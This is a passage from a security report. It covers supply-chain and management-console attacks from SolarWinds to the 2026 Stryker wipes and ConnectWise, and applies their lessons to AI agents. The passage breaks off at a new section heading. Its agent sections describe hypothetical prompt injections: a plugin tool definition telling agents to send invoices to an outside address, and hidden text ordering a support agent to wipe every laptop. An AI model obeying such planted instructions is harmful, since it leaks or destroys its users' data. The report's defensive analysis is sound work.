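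Delaying updates also leaves known vulnerabilities open. On 30 December 2020, 17 days after telling agencies to disconnect the altered versions of Orion, CISA gave agencies still running other versions until the end of the next day to install a new one. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020) cites both disclosed and undisclosed vulnerabilities as the reason. CISA's general advice for rebuilt Orion servers was to install every update within 48 hours. A customer who waited nine months to install each update would have avoided the backdoor but been exposed in the meantime to attackers much less skilled than the SVR.

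SolarWinds' own remedy was to build each release in three separate environments, with different credentials, and compare the results. An attacker who altered only one build would produce a mismatch. This would have caught the 2020 attack unless the attackers had entered all three environments. It requires extra machines and staff time but does not delay customers' security fixes. It would not detect a malicious change to the source code, because all three builds would contain the change.

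Staging is much better at catching accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. The update supplied 21 values to code that expected 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

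No attacker was involved in CrowdStrike's faulty update, and the damage was immediate and obvious. A release to 1% of customers would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not this type of update, which described new attack methods and went to everyone at once so that protection arrived quickly. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages too, so customers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack.

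### Separate identity systems and protected keys

Better protection for the identity server would have limited what an intruder could do after guessing a password, whereas a firewall around Orion or a slower update would not have stopped that intruder. The NSA observed that the security of cloud accounts depended directly on the on-site machines that authenticate users and sign tokens, and it advised organisations to harden those machines.

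One way to protect the signing key is to administer the identity server separately. Its administrators use dedicated accounts and computers, and no general monitoring tool holds a credential that can control the server. An intruder on Orion then has no direct path to the key. CISA required part of this separation when it told organisations not to give their on-premises copies of Orion any cloud identity accounts.

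Separating monitoring from control of the identity server means that the organisation pays for extra computers and accounts, and its monitoring staff can no longer repair the server themselves when it fails at night. None of the government reports identifies a victim that this separation saved, so the argument for it is based on the path the attackers took.

Another option is to make the key hard to copy. Okta, an identity services company, encrypts each customer's signing certificate and protects the master key with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys. Okta's *SAML Certificate Security* (2020) claims that no system or employee can access the private key material, though this is a vendor's description of its own product. Some system must still be able to use the key to sign tokens, and an intruder who controls that system can request false tokens without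 copying the key.

This is still an improvement, because the SVR could use a copied key to forge tokens anywhere until the victim replaced it. If the key never leaves its device, an intruder has to stay inside the network and request each signature, and the device can log the requests. The organisation also needs a spare device, since nobody can log in if the only one breaks. If it hands the work to a provider instead, it relies on a company that signs for many customers, which creates a larger command network.

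Attackers can also bypass a well-protected key. According to the NSA, some gained enough privileges to create their own keys or set up a false login system that the cloud service trusted. An organisation therefore has to restrict who can add a trusted key as carefully as it guards the existing one.

### The update channel for AI agents

An organisation with many agents can change the system prompt, tool definitions and plugins for all of them at once, or replace their language model with a newer version. The system prompt is the standing text that sets out an agent's role and rules. Tool definitions describe what each tool does and how to call it. Plugins add tools, code or instructions, often from another company. Whoever controls the channel for these changes can influence every agent that accepts them, and can use the agents' credentials to reach much of what the agents can.

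Suppose the clerk's firm runs 200 agents, and a supplier updates a plugin for checking invoices. The update adds a sentence to the plugin's tool definition telling agents to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address "for validation". It carries the supplier's valid signature, as Orion's updates did. The agents comply because tool definitions are part of the text they are meant to obey.

The firm has one advantage over SolarWinds' customers, few of whom could have examined the compiled program they received. Prompts and tool definitions are short and written in plain text, so a reviewer can compare the old and new versions and notice the added sentence, if the firm blocks changes until someone has read them. Code in a plugin takes longer to check. Nobody can tell how a language model's behaviour has changed by reading its billions of numbers, so the firm has to test a new model by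 using it.

Staged release works well for catching ordinary faults in a new model. If the firm first gives the model to ten agents that each handle 50 tasks a day, it sees 3,000 tasks in six days. An error that occurs independently in one task in 1,000 then has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, though someone still has to recognise it. But an instruction that takes effect only when an invoice names a particular customer may never be triggered during the trial, just as Orion's backdoor showed little activity on most machines. Staging also delays any prompt or model that resists a newly discovered injection, so the firm, like Orion's customers, must choose between getting repairs quickly and having time to notice a bad update.

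Outbound limits are harder to apply to agents than to Orion, which had no reason to contact unknown servers. An agent that only reconciles invoices with the firm's accounts can run without internet access, but the clerk's agent has to email people outside the firm, and a research agent has to open unfamiliar websites. The firm can block the connections that these agents do not need, but an attacker may be able to send data out through the rest.

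The lesson about signing keys applies to AI agents with fewer changes. If a firm's credential broker (the service that issues its agents' tokens) signs every token with one key, anyone who steals that key can pose as any of the 200 agents. The thief does not have to mislead a language model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not prevent the attack.

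## The wiping of Stryker's devices, 2026

Stryker is a medical technology company in Kalamazoo, Michigan, with 56,000 employees. It managed their laptops and phones through Microsoft Intune, a web console that installs software, enforces security settings and can erase a device remotely, for example when someone loses a phone. On 11 March 2026, attackers with administrator access to the console used the erase command on tens of thousands of devices. Unlike the KA-SAT attackers, they did not need to supply their own wiper.

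### How many devices

Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility. The group said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries (Krebs on Security, 2026).

A source familiar with the attack told the news site BleepingComputer that almost 80,000 devices were wiped. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, which relays what the source said, the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant, and sent the wipe commands from the new account. BleepingComputer's report, reposted as Fixed Intel's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*, puts the wipes between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC,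 an average of more than 400 devices a minute.

The lower figure is better supported, although it comes from one anonymous source. It implies 1.4 devices per employee, compared with at least 3.6 for the attackers' figure. Stryker's website lists employees in 61 countries, not 79, and investigators found no evidence for Handala's claim to have stolen 50 terabytes of data. Ensar Seker, security chief at the company SOCRadar, warned in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* that such groups often exaggerate for psychological effect. Stryker gave no device count in its updates of 13 to 23 March.

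Stryker first said it had found no malware, but its *Customer Updates* (2026) reported on 23 March that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, and the company did not connect it with the wiping.

### What stopped and what kept working

The wipe also hit employees' own phones. An unnamed employee told the Irish Examiner that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped". That claim is probably too broad, but BleepingComputer reported that people who had enrolled personal devices for work lost personal data. An employee who enrols a phone to read work email may not realise that this lets whoever controls the company's console erase their family photographs.

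Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. In Michigan, employees received a text message just before 7:30 a.m. telling them not to connect to the network, even through Outlook or Teams on a phone, according to WCBM's *‘Severe, global disruption’ affecting Michigan-based Stryker’s computer network*. The wiping had reportedly ended about three and a half hours earlier. The security team may have noticed it well before the text went out, but the warning came too late to save any device.

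The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Customers had to order through sales representatives, and hospitals rescheduled some operations planned for the week of 16 March because personalised implants were late. On 23 March, Stryker was still bringing plants back online. An estimate based on the cost of replacing laptops would have missed most of this harm.

Stryker's medical products kept working. Many do not connect to its corporate network, and others run on hospitals' own servers or on separate Amazon and Google clouds. One service, Vocera Ease, may have been less separate, because it runs on Amazon's cloud but authenticates users through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Stryker said the attack did not affect that component, but did not say whether the service used the same tenant as the corporate network. If so, a Global Administrator might have been able to lock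 out its users without access to Amazon's cloud.

Accounts also conflict over whether the attack disrupted Lifenet, which sends patients' heart readings from ambulances to hospitals. *The Stryker Story*, an article by the security vendor Guardz, reports that transmission failed across most of Maryland, but Stryker said the system worked normally. Stryker also said that some hospitals or their suppliers might have paused transmissions themselves. If so, both accounts could be right, and the outage would have resulted from that precaution rather than directly from the attack.

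### Second-person approval

Microsoft (2026) published advice on securing Intune within days of the attack, and CISA (2026) urged organisations to follow it. Both recommended requiring a second administrator's approval for wipes, scripts and changes to administrator roles. The feature already existed, and CISA had described it in *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111*. Stryker has not said in its updates whether it had turned the feature on.

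Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* sets out the procedure. The organisation first creates a policy that names a type of action, such as wiping, and a group of approvers. An administrator who wants to wipe a laptop submits a request with a reason, and Intune holds it until a different administrator from the group approves or rejects it. After approval, the first administrator has to return and select "Complete" before the wipe begins. Global Administrators also need a second person's approval.

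An attacker with one ordinary administrator account could therefore only request a wipe. With two accounts, the attacker's success depends on who can approve requests. Suppose a firm has 20 administrators who can all request wipes. If all 20 can also approve them, any two stolen accounts are enough. If only three can approve, two accounts stolen at random include an approver 28% of the time. A real attacker would look up the approvers and target them, so those three accounts need the strongest protection.

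Reinhard (2026), writing for the software vendor Recast, says in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* that requiring approval for wipes would have "stopped that attack dead in its tracks". But he also says that it gives no protection against a compromised Global Administrator, who can create a second account, add it to the approver group and approve their own requests. The attackers at Stryker reportedly had a Global Administrator account, so his second statement is closer to the facts. Requiring approval would have added a few steps and perhaps some minutes to the attack, and each step would have given defenders another event to notice.

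The attacker could also try to delete the approval policy. Microsoft lets an organisation require a second administrator's approval for this. But the attacker could still try to change who is in the approver group, because its membership is stored in Entra ID, outside Intune's approval policies. A firm that wants the approval requirement to constrain its most powerful account has to keep the list of approvers somewhere that account cannot edit.

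Requiring approval also causes everyday problems. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so a phone lost at night may not be wiped until someone calls a second administrator. A rule requiring approval for role changes can also block the role assignments that approvers need before they can approve anything. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the rule. Microsoft also recommends an emergency procedure with a review afterwards. Since a review would not restore 80,000 wiped devices, the emergency account needs at least as much protection as the normal route.

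### Administrators limited to groups of devices

Least privilege limits both the actions an administrator can take and the devices they can take them on. Intune can enforce both limits. A help-desk role might allow restarting a laptop but not erasing it, and a scope tag can confine an administrator to the devices of one region or business unit.

If Stryker had divided 80,000 devices equally among 20 regional administrators, one stolen regional account could have wiped 4,000. Two would have reached 8,000.

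A Global Administrator is not confined to a region, so this limit would also have failed once the attackers had created a Global Administrator account. But an account that only manages devices should not be able to create one. Either the stolen account had more rights than its work required, or the attackers found another way to gain higher privileges from it. In the first case, a properly limited role would have stopped the attack before the other controls were needed.

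Microsoft therefore advises against using the most powerful roles for daily work. An administrator can instead activate such a role for a limited time, after logging in again and, if the firm requires it, getting approval. The security consultancy TrustedSec's plan for securing Intune starts with removing permanent administrator roles and turning on approval. It leaves regional limits for the following two weeks because they need planning. That order makes sense because regional limits do little while several people hold permanent accounts that can override them.

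### Phishing-resistant sign-in

A one-time code from a phone does not protect against a fake login page, because the attacker can enter the code on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware security key, tie the login to the real site's address, so a response given to a fake page does not work on the real site.

Stryker's updates do not explain how the attackers took over the first account, so it is unclear whether a hardware key would have helped. If they tricked the administrator into entering a password and code, a key would probably have stopped them. It would not have helped if they took over a computer where the administrator was already logged in, or copied the token that kept the session open. For those cases, Microsoft recommends separate, better-protected computers for administrators and a fresh login before sensitive actions.

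The control also has to be in place before the break-in. Attackers who can create an administrator account can register their own security key for it, and every later login will then pass the check.

### Limits on rate and number

All these controls try to establish who is giving a command or whether someone else agrees with it. A cap on the number of wipes slows a mass command whether or not the command is legitimate.

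Suppose Intune had capped Stryker at 50 wipes an hour across the whole company, and the security team had detected the attack and cut off access after two hours. The attackers would have erased 100 devices, compared with about 53,000 at the reported average rate. Wiping all 80,000 under the cap would have taken 1,600 hours, or about 67 days. The number of devices lost is at most the hourly cap multiplied by the hours until someone stops the attack, so a cap also limits the damage from slow detection. Even if nobody had noticed for a 60-hour weekend, the attackers would have erased 3,000 devices.

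The cap has to count devices, not commands, because one command can send a script to every laptop. It also has to cover destructive actions other than wiping, since Reinhard warns that an attacker who cannot wipe devices will try to "retire" them, which removes company data, or push out a malicious script. And it has to apply to the whole company, because with a limit of 50 an hour for each account, an attacker who created 20 accounts could wipe 1,000 devices an hour.

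Under a cap of 100 wipes, the attackers could still have used all 100 on computers that run production lines, so a company may need a lower limit for those. Like a limit on commands to modems, the cap also slows legitimate work. A firm could let a second administrator raise the limit for a large job, such as replacing old laptops, and have the increase take effect a day later, which would leave time to cancel a malicious one. If a Global Administrator could raise the limit immediately, the cap would barely have slowed the attack on Stryker, because the attackers could have raised it first.

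Neither CISA nor Microsoft recommended a cap. A cap controlled by someone outside the tenant would have been the most useful addition, because it could still limit the damage after every login and approval had failed.

### Firewall management servers

Attackers have continued to target such consoles. *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) lists attacks on Ivanti and Fortinet management tools alongside the one on Stryker. Two cases reported later in the year show what an intruder can gain from a console without wiping anything.

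*Unit 42 Uncovers PEERSTITCH, a Stealthy FortiGate Implant* (Gott and Westfall, October 2026) describes a September 2024 intrusion at a company that runs networks for other firms. The attackers exploited a flaw in one FortiManager, a Fortinet appliance that manages many firewalls. According to IntelFusions' *Hackers turn one FortiManager into keys to 500 firewalls* (2026), they copied the settings, encrypted passwords and private keys of more than 500 firewalls, some belonging to the company's clients. They also ordered firewalls to record passing traffic, and later logged in with passwords recovered from the stolen files. The researchers confirmed that the clients' material was exposed, but not that anyone had used it to break in.

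Check Point also makes firewalls and a server that controls them. GreyNoise's *An Active Intrusion Campaign Against Check Point Security Management Servers* (2026) reports attacks on at least 22 organisations, including governments, banks and energy companies, between 17 October and 2 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* (2026) adds that the attackers controlled 24 management servers in 17 countries. They copied firewall databases and the files each organisation uses to issue certificates to its own machines, and in at least one case switched off firewall rules.

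Check Point said the attackers had used a flaw that let them log in as a full administrator without a password. It had disclosed the flaw in July, when a fix was available. GreyNoise saw the attackers use the flaw but could not tell how they had first got in. According to CrowdSec's *Check Point Management Server Takeover (CVE-2026-93616)* (2026), a second flaw in the same servers came under attack on 23 July, two months before Check Point fixed it.

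Phishing-resistant sign-in does not help when a flaw lets the attacker skip the login. A short list of computers allowed to connect to the server would have helped, because the July flaw worked only where the server was reachable and had no such restriction. A cap on commands would not have protected the FortiManager's secrets, since one archive held the settings of every firewall.

### Bulk actions by AI agents

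Suppose the support agent in the clerk's firm can also wipe lost laptops. It receives a support request with hidden text saying that all 1,000 laptops are infected and it must erase them immediately. The agent is properly logged in, so stronger sign-in would not prevent the wipes. If its token covers only one department's 100 laptops, the other 900 are safe. If the wiping tool also allows only three wipes a day, the firm loses three laptops that day, even if the agent tries to carry out the whole request.

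Irreversible bulk actions therefore need limits that the agent's own credential cannot lift. The tool's server must count the actions, and the agent's token must not let it change the limit, create accounts or choose approvers. The firm's 200 agents should also share one daily limit. If each could wipe three laptops a day, a prompt injection that reached all of them could wipe 600 in a day.

Actions above the cap should require a person's approval, though how carefully people check agents' requests is a separate problem. A second agent built on the same language model would be a poor substitute because the same fault could cause both agents to fail.

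The firm also has to check that its approval rule applies to agents. Reinhard found in April 2026 that Intune required approval only for actions taken under a person's identity, so a program with its own credentials and the right permissions could wipe devices without approval. Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval* describes a more recent change in enforcement that affects automation scripts and outside tools, so Microsoft may have narrowed this gap. The firm can test this by having its agent request a wipe of a spare laptop and checking whether Intune holds the request until a second person approves it.

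## Salesloft Drift, 2025, and ConnectWise, 2026

Many of the programs with access to a company's cloud data belong to outside suppliers. A sales team may connect a chat agent to its customer records, or an IT department may connect a backup service to everyone's mail. A supplier with hundreds of customers holds credentials for all of them, and an attacker who breaks in may be able to use those credentials. This happened at Salesloft in August 2025 and at ConnectWise in October 2026.

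### How OAuth grants lasting access

Suppose the clerk's firm keeps its customer records in Salesforce, a cloud service for sales teams, and wants to connect them to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales. The connection uses OAuth, a standard for giving an application access to an account without giving it the password. An administrator clicks "connect" in Drift and logs in on Salesforce's own login page with a password and a second factor. The page then shows the permissions Drift requests, and the administrator approves them.

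Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token. Drift sends the access token with every request for data, and this token usually expires within hours. The refresh token serves only to obtain new access tokens and may stay valid until someone revokes it. Drift can therefore look up a customer even when nobody at the firm is logged in. Salesforce does not ask for the password or second factor again, because the administrator has already approved the access. These tokens usually work for whoever presents them, so a thief does not need the password or second factor either.

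Microsoft 365 also lets an application sign in as itself. When an administrator approves the application, Microsoft 365 records it and its permissions in the firm's tenant. The application can then get an access token by presenting a credential held by the supplier and naming the tenant. It can repeat this process at any time, so it needs no refresh token. In *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026), Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps explains that multi-factor authentication does not apply to such a sign-in because it involves no user or device.

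### The Drift tokens

From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 used Drift's tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI*. Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". Both statements can be true, because 700 organisations are a small share of Salesforce's customers and Google did not say that all 700 had lost data.

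Google analyst Tyler McLellan told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. They did not need to mislead the chat agent with a prompt injection. They then used a Python program to automate the theft from each organisation. The records they queried included customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and "cases", which are mostly support requests (The Hacker News, 2025).

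### Keys in support records

The attackers were probably after credentials more than sales data. They copied the records to their own servers and searched them for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and credentials for VPNs and Snowflake, a cloud database service. Such secrets end up in support records because a customer whose connection fails may paste the key into a message asking for help. A text search can find them easily. For example, the identifier of a long-lived Amazon key starts with AKIA. If one record in 10,000 contains a working key, a company with 50,000 records has five on average.

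Each working key adds an arrow to the graph, from the Salesforce records to whatever the key opens. Drift's tokens did not grant access to anyone's Amazon account, but a thief could have entered one with a key found in the records, just as the password in the clerk's spreadsheet led to the management console. A key in a support request may also belong to the customer who sent it, so the thief's reach could extend to organisations that never used Drift.

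It is unclear how far the attackers got with these keys. When Google published its findings in late August 2025, its incident response firm had not seen anyone use the keys in the investigations it had under way. Cory Michal, security chief at AppOmni, told The Hacker News that many of the victims were security and technology companies, and that the thefts might be an "opening move" against their customers.

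A company can reduce this danger by scanning its records for keys and replacing any it finds, and by having its support form reject messages that contain one. Scanning works well for keys with a fixed format but misses passwords written in ordinary sentences. Limiting how many records an application can read per hour would help protect both. A chat agent that looks up one buyer at a time doesn't need to export a whole database, though a backup service does.

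### The ConnectWise credential

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run IT for other, mostly small, businesses. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly called SkyKick, copies data from customers' Microsoft 365 tenants, so it needs to read each tenant's mailboxes, files, Teams messages and directory of users, groups and applications. It also needs write access to restore deleted mailboxes and files. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) points out that anyone with the application's credential has the same access in every tenant that approved it.

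The attackers first tried to guess passwords. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins to 327 accounts at eight organisations in the four days to 14 October, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). None of the guesses worked. The next day, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, someone at one of the same internet addresses signed in to customers' tenants as ConnectWise Cloud Backup, moving to another tenant every few seconds. The security company Huntress, which detected these sign-ins, concluded that a script was working through a list.

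Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. ARTEX is a freely available set of AI agents that carries out each stage of a break-in with little human help. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes its own evidence as consistent with this, with a person steering scripted tools. But the agents mainly added speed, since an ordinary script could have signed in to one tenant after another once the attackers held the credential.

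ConnectWise declared its investigation complete on 18 November. In its advisories, the company confirmed that someone had used its application credentials without permission, but did not explain how the attackers obtained them.

### How many tenants

Published counts of the affected tenants range from 162 to more than 2,250, largely because they measure different things.

Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants by the evening of 16 October. Two days later, *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) put Huntress's count at roughly 173. Both figures are minimums, because Huntress can see only the logs of organisations it protects. Huntress said in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact In ConnectWise Cloud Backup* (Burke, 2026) that it had reviewed more than 10,000 tenants with ConnectWise applications and could not give a complete count.

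Microsoft wrote on 21 October that ARTEX had let the group "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, and gave a rate of 2,900 attempted sign-ins a minute. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* takes "reach" to mean that the agents attempted to sign in to those tenants, which is the most natural reading. Kapko notes that Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised. He also gives 2,900 a minute as the peak rate of the earlier password guessing, so that figure may not apply to the use of the ConnectWise credential.

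The figure of nearly 1,000 comes from the Security Buzz headline *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). It could plausibly be a later, wider count of successful sign-ins, but the headline doesn't define "reached" or give the source of the count.

| Date in 2026 | Tenants | Source | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | 162 | Huntress, in IntelFusions | Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins that Huntress could see |
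| 18 October | About 173 | Huntress, in Trent | The same, two days later |
| 21 October | More than 2,250 | Microsoft, in Kapko | Tenants "reached", probably including failed attempts |
| 11 November | Nearly 1,000 | Security Buzz | Tenants "reached", not defined in the headline |

None of these figures measures how much data was stolen. A successful sign-in gives the attacker a token, which they may or may not use. Huntress found no sign that anyone had opened mail or files in the one audit log it examined in detail, but reading the directory leaves no entry in that log. ConnectWise cannot tell whether data was stolen because it has no access to its customers' logs, and the customers may not be able to tell either. ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) warn that Microsoft normally keeps sign-in records for only seven days on its free plan. A customer on that plan would have lost its record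 of 15 October by about 22 October unless it had saved a copy.

Huntress also saw attempts on 16 tenants in fields such as national security and critical minerals. According to Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026), all the attempts failed. In the tenants that had never approved the ConnectWise application, they failed because the application was not there, and the credential did not work without the customer's approval.

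### New credentials that outlast the old one

In one customer's tenant, at 03:44 UTC on 15 October, a related ConnectWise application for managing Teams gave itself the Global Administrator role. It then added new secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications: Huntress's security product and a tool that a managed service provider used to run its customers' systems. IntelFusions reports that the sequence took about five minutes. Huntress could not firmly tie it to the sign-ins that began two and a half hours later, because the log entries contained no source address.

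Whoever added the new secrets no longer needed ConnectWise, because the secrets belonged to other applications and would keep working after ConnectWise cancelled its own credential. The secret for the service provider's tool might also have given access to the tenants of the provider's other customers. The SolarWinds attackers had added credentials to their victims' applications for the same purpose.

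Microsoft told customers that the attackers had also tried to add credentials to the backup application's record in each tenant. Microsoft thought they had probably used permissions that customers had granted, including Directory.ReadWrite.All, which allows changes to much of the directory. An intruder with write access to a mailbox can damage it, and one who can also create credentials can keep coming back. A customer therefore has to look for new secrets, roles, users and mail-forwarding rules even after disconnecting the backup service.

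### Many tokens or one master credential

Drift held a separate token for each customer, whereas ConnectWise could enter every customer's tenant with one application credential. Each Drift token opened only one organisation's data, but this separation did little to limit the attackers because they reached all the tokens through Salesloft. The store of tokens was a common cause of failure, like the password shared by ten consoles.

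A stolen store of tokens, however, gives access only to the organisations whose tokens it held when it was copied, while the ConnectWise credential would also have opened the tenants of customers who signed up later. Separate tokens also let a supplier disconnect one customer without disturbing the others, whereas ConnectWise had to disconnect everyone.

To extend their reach, the Drift attackers searched customers' data for keys that people had left there, whereas in at least one ConnectWise customer's tenant someone created new keys. Removing write access would have prevented the creation of new keys but not the search for existing ones.

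ConnectWise's design was not unusual. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in Synology Active Backup for Microsoft 365 exposes credentials* (2025) describes a flaw in another company's backup product that exposed a master credential the year before.

### Separate keys for each customer

Separate keys limit an attack only if no single machine can read them all. Suppose a backup supplier has 2,000 customers and divides the work among 20 servers, each with the keys of 100 customers. An intruder on one server can then enter 100 customers' tenants instead of 2,000. The benefit disappears if one administrator account controls all 20 servers, or if every server can fetch any customer's key from a shared store.

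The supplier also has to manage many more secrets. Replacing each of the 2,000 keys every 90 days means replacing about 22 a day, which requires an automated system that can write every key. That system needs as much protection as the old master credential. A cloud provider can be another shared weakness. In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed that a flaw in one of its services for managing connections between programs might have exposed credentials stored there. ConnectWise found no sign of misuse but replaced its customers' keys for that service as a precaution.

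An AI agent that serves several customers is safest when it runs as a separate copy for each customer, with only that customer's key. A prompt injection in one customer's mail then cannot make the agent open another customer's files. If one running agent holds all the keys, it can be misled into using any of them.

### Tokens tied to a machine or network

A sender-bound token works only if the client proves, when it makes a request, that it holds a particular private key. The service records the key's fingerprint in the token. If the key is stored in hardware that does not release it, a copied token is useless on another machine. This would probably have stopped the Drift attackers from using the tokens on their own computers. They would have had to work from inside Salesloft's systems, as an intruder must when a signing key cannot leave its device.

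Binding the access tokens to a key would not have helped at ConnectWise. The attackers held the credential used to obtain tokens, so they could have requested new ones bound to their own key. Preventing this requires a credential that cannot be copied.

ConnectWise has since moved in this direction with a new backup application that stores no secret. Microsoft's identity service trusts ConnectWise's systems directly and issues them short-lived tokens. This makes theft less likely, but an intruder who controls those systems could still request a token for every tenant that has approved the new application. In the expected-loss formula, the change lowers p(v), the chance of a break-in, but leaves D(v), the value within reach, about the same.

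A simpler defence would have been a rule that accepted sign-ins only from Cloud Backup's usual addresses. The service normally connected from private addresses inside Microsoft's cloud, but the sign-ins on 15 October came from a commercial hosting company, so the rule would have blocked them. Customers could not set such a rule with Microsoft's standard tool. ConnectWise explains that the tool covers applications registered in the customer's own tenant, but not those that a supplier runs for many customers. A customer could get this protection by registering a separate application for its backups, if the supplier supports that, but many small businesses have nobody to maintain one.

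Neither kind of binding protects an agent from prompt injection, because a misled agent sends its requests from the right machine with the right key.

### Separating reading from writing

A backup service reads data every day but may restore something only a few times a year. The supplier could use one application with read-only access for backups and a separate one with write access for restores, and the customer could switch on the restore application only when needed. An intruder with the backup application's credential could copy mail and files but could not create a secret or assign a role. Restoring a mailbox should not require permission to change the directory, so the restore application could have narrower rights for most jobs.

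This delays recovery when something goes wrong. A firm that has lost its files to an attack may also have lost the administrator account that switches on the restore application. It needs a second way to approve a restore, kept outside the tenant, and should test it beforehand.

This separation would have done little for Drift's customers, because the attackers needed only to read data. Limiting what Drift could read would have helped more. A chat agent that answers questions from potential buyers may need product details and the names of sales staff, but it probably does not need years of support cases. The firm could let the agent read only the fields it needs, though the agent would then be unable to answer some questions.

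### Expiry of unused grants

Businesses change suppliers and forget the old connections. ConnectWise asked service providers to check even those customers whose SkyKick connections were dormant. Some of these connections still appeared under the old name. One provider, Progressive Computing, found one customer with a SkyKick product, which was already disabled. It now audits the applications in every tenant it manages, which its co-founder Robert Cioffi told Burke "means a lot of work".

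Automatic expiry would handle part of this. If grants lapsed after 90 days without use, a stolen supplier credential would no longer give access to most former customers' tenants. Current customers would still be exposed, because their nightly backups keep the grants active. Expiry would also miss a forgotten service that still signs in on schedule, since those sign-ins count as use even if nobody at the firm needs the service. For these cases, the firm needs grants that expire on a fixed date unless someone renews them. It also has to exempt emergency tools, such as a restore application, or set reminders to renew them. Otherwise they would lapse through lack of use and be unavailable when the firm needed them.

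Limiting the life of new secrets would also help. If tenants had refused any secret valid for more than 30 days, the ones set to last until 2028 could not have existed. An intruder would have had to return each month to renew a secret, giving defenders more chances to notice.

### Central revocation

On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active access and refresh token for Drift's connection to Salesforce. Google said the attacks then stopped, though the attackers may already have been finishing, since Google had dated the thefts until "at least" 18 August. Even so, the cancellation closed hundreds of organisations' connections without each one having to act.

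The revocation covered only the connections the two companies knew were at risk and could control. Customers who had linked Drift to other services with their own keys had to replace the keys themselves. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that on 28 August, Google confirmed the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which gave limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. Nobody could take back the records already copied to the attackers' servers, or cancel from one place the keys those records contained.

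ConnectWise cancelled its shared credentials and disabled seven application identities on 17 October 2026, about two days after the wave of sign-ins. It warned that access tokens issued before then might keep working until they expired. A fast attacker can do a great deal in the remaining hour, so the service has to reject existing tokens too, as Salesforce did. The same applies to an AI agent that can delete a database in seconds.

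ConnectWise says it discovered the problem on 14 October, the day before those sign-ins. Revoking the credential immediately would have prevented them, but it would also have stopped every customer's backups on an early suspicion, and ConnectWise may not yet have known which credential was at risk. A supplier can decide faster if it has agreed in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may order one.

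After the shutdown, customers could not make or restore backups for 11 days, until 28 October, and then only after approving the new application in each tenant. The stored backups were encrypted and isolated, and ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had touched them, but a customer who lost files during those 11 days could not have restored them from those backups. A firm that depends on one backup service needs a second copy of its data that it can restore without the supplier.

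Central revocation also requires a central point of control. In November 2026, attackers abused third-party add-ons for ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote support product. ConnectWise disabled the add-ons in about 400 cloud environments, but it could not do so for customers who ran ScreenConnect on their own servers, so it had to ask them to act.

A firm can keep the switch that revokes access separate from the system that grants it. For example, it could give its security team a credential that can cancel the tokens of all 200 of its agents but cannot issue tokens or read data. A thief who stole this credential could stop the agents' work, which might be serious, but could not use it to open any files.

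## The Binance theft, 2026

Binance is a large exchange where customers deposit, trade and withdraw cryptocurrency. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from it. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied involvement. The attackers went through three engineers' computers, using one of Binance's own AI tools to get from one engineer to the others. Unlike the Stryker attackers, they had no single console to target.

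### From a sham interview to the wallets

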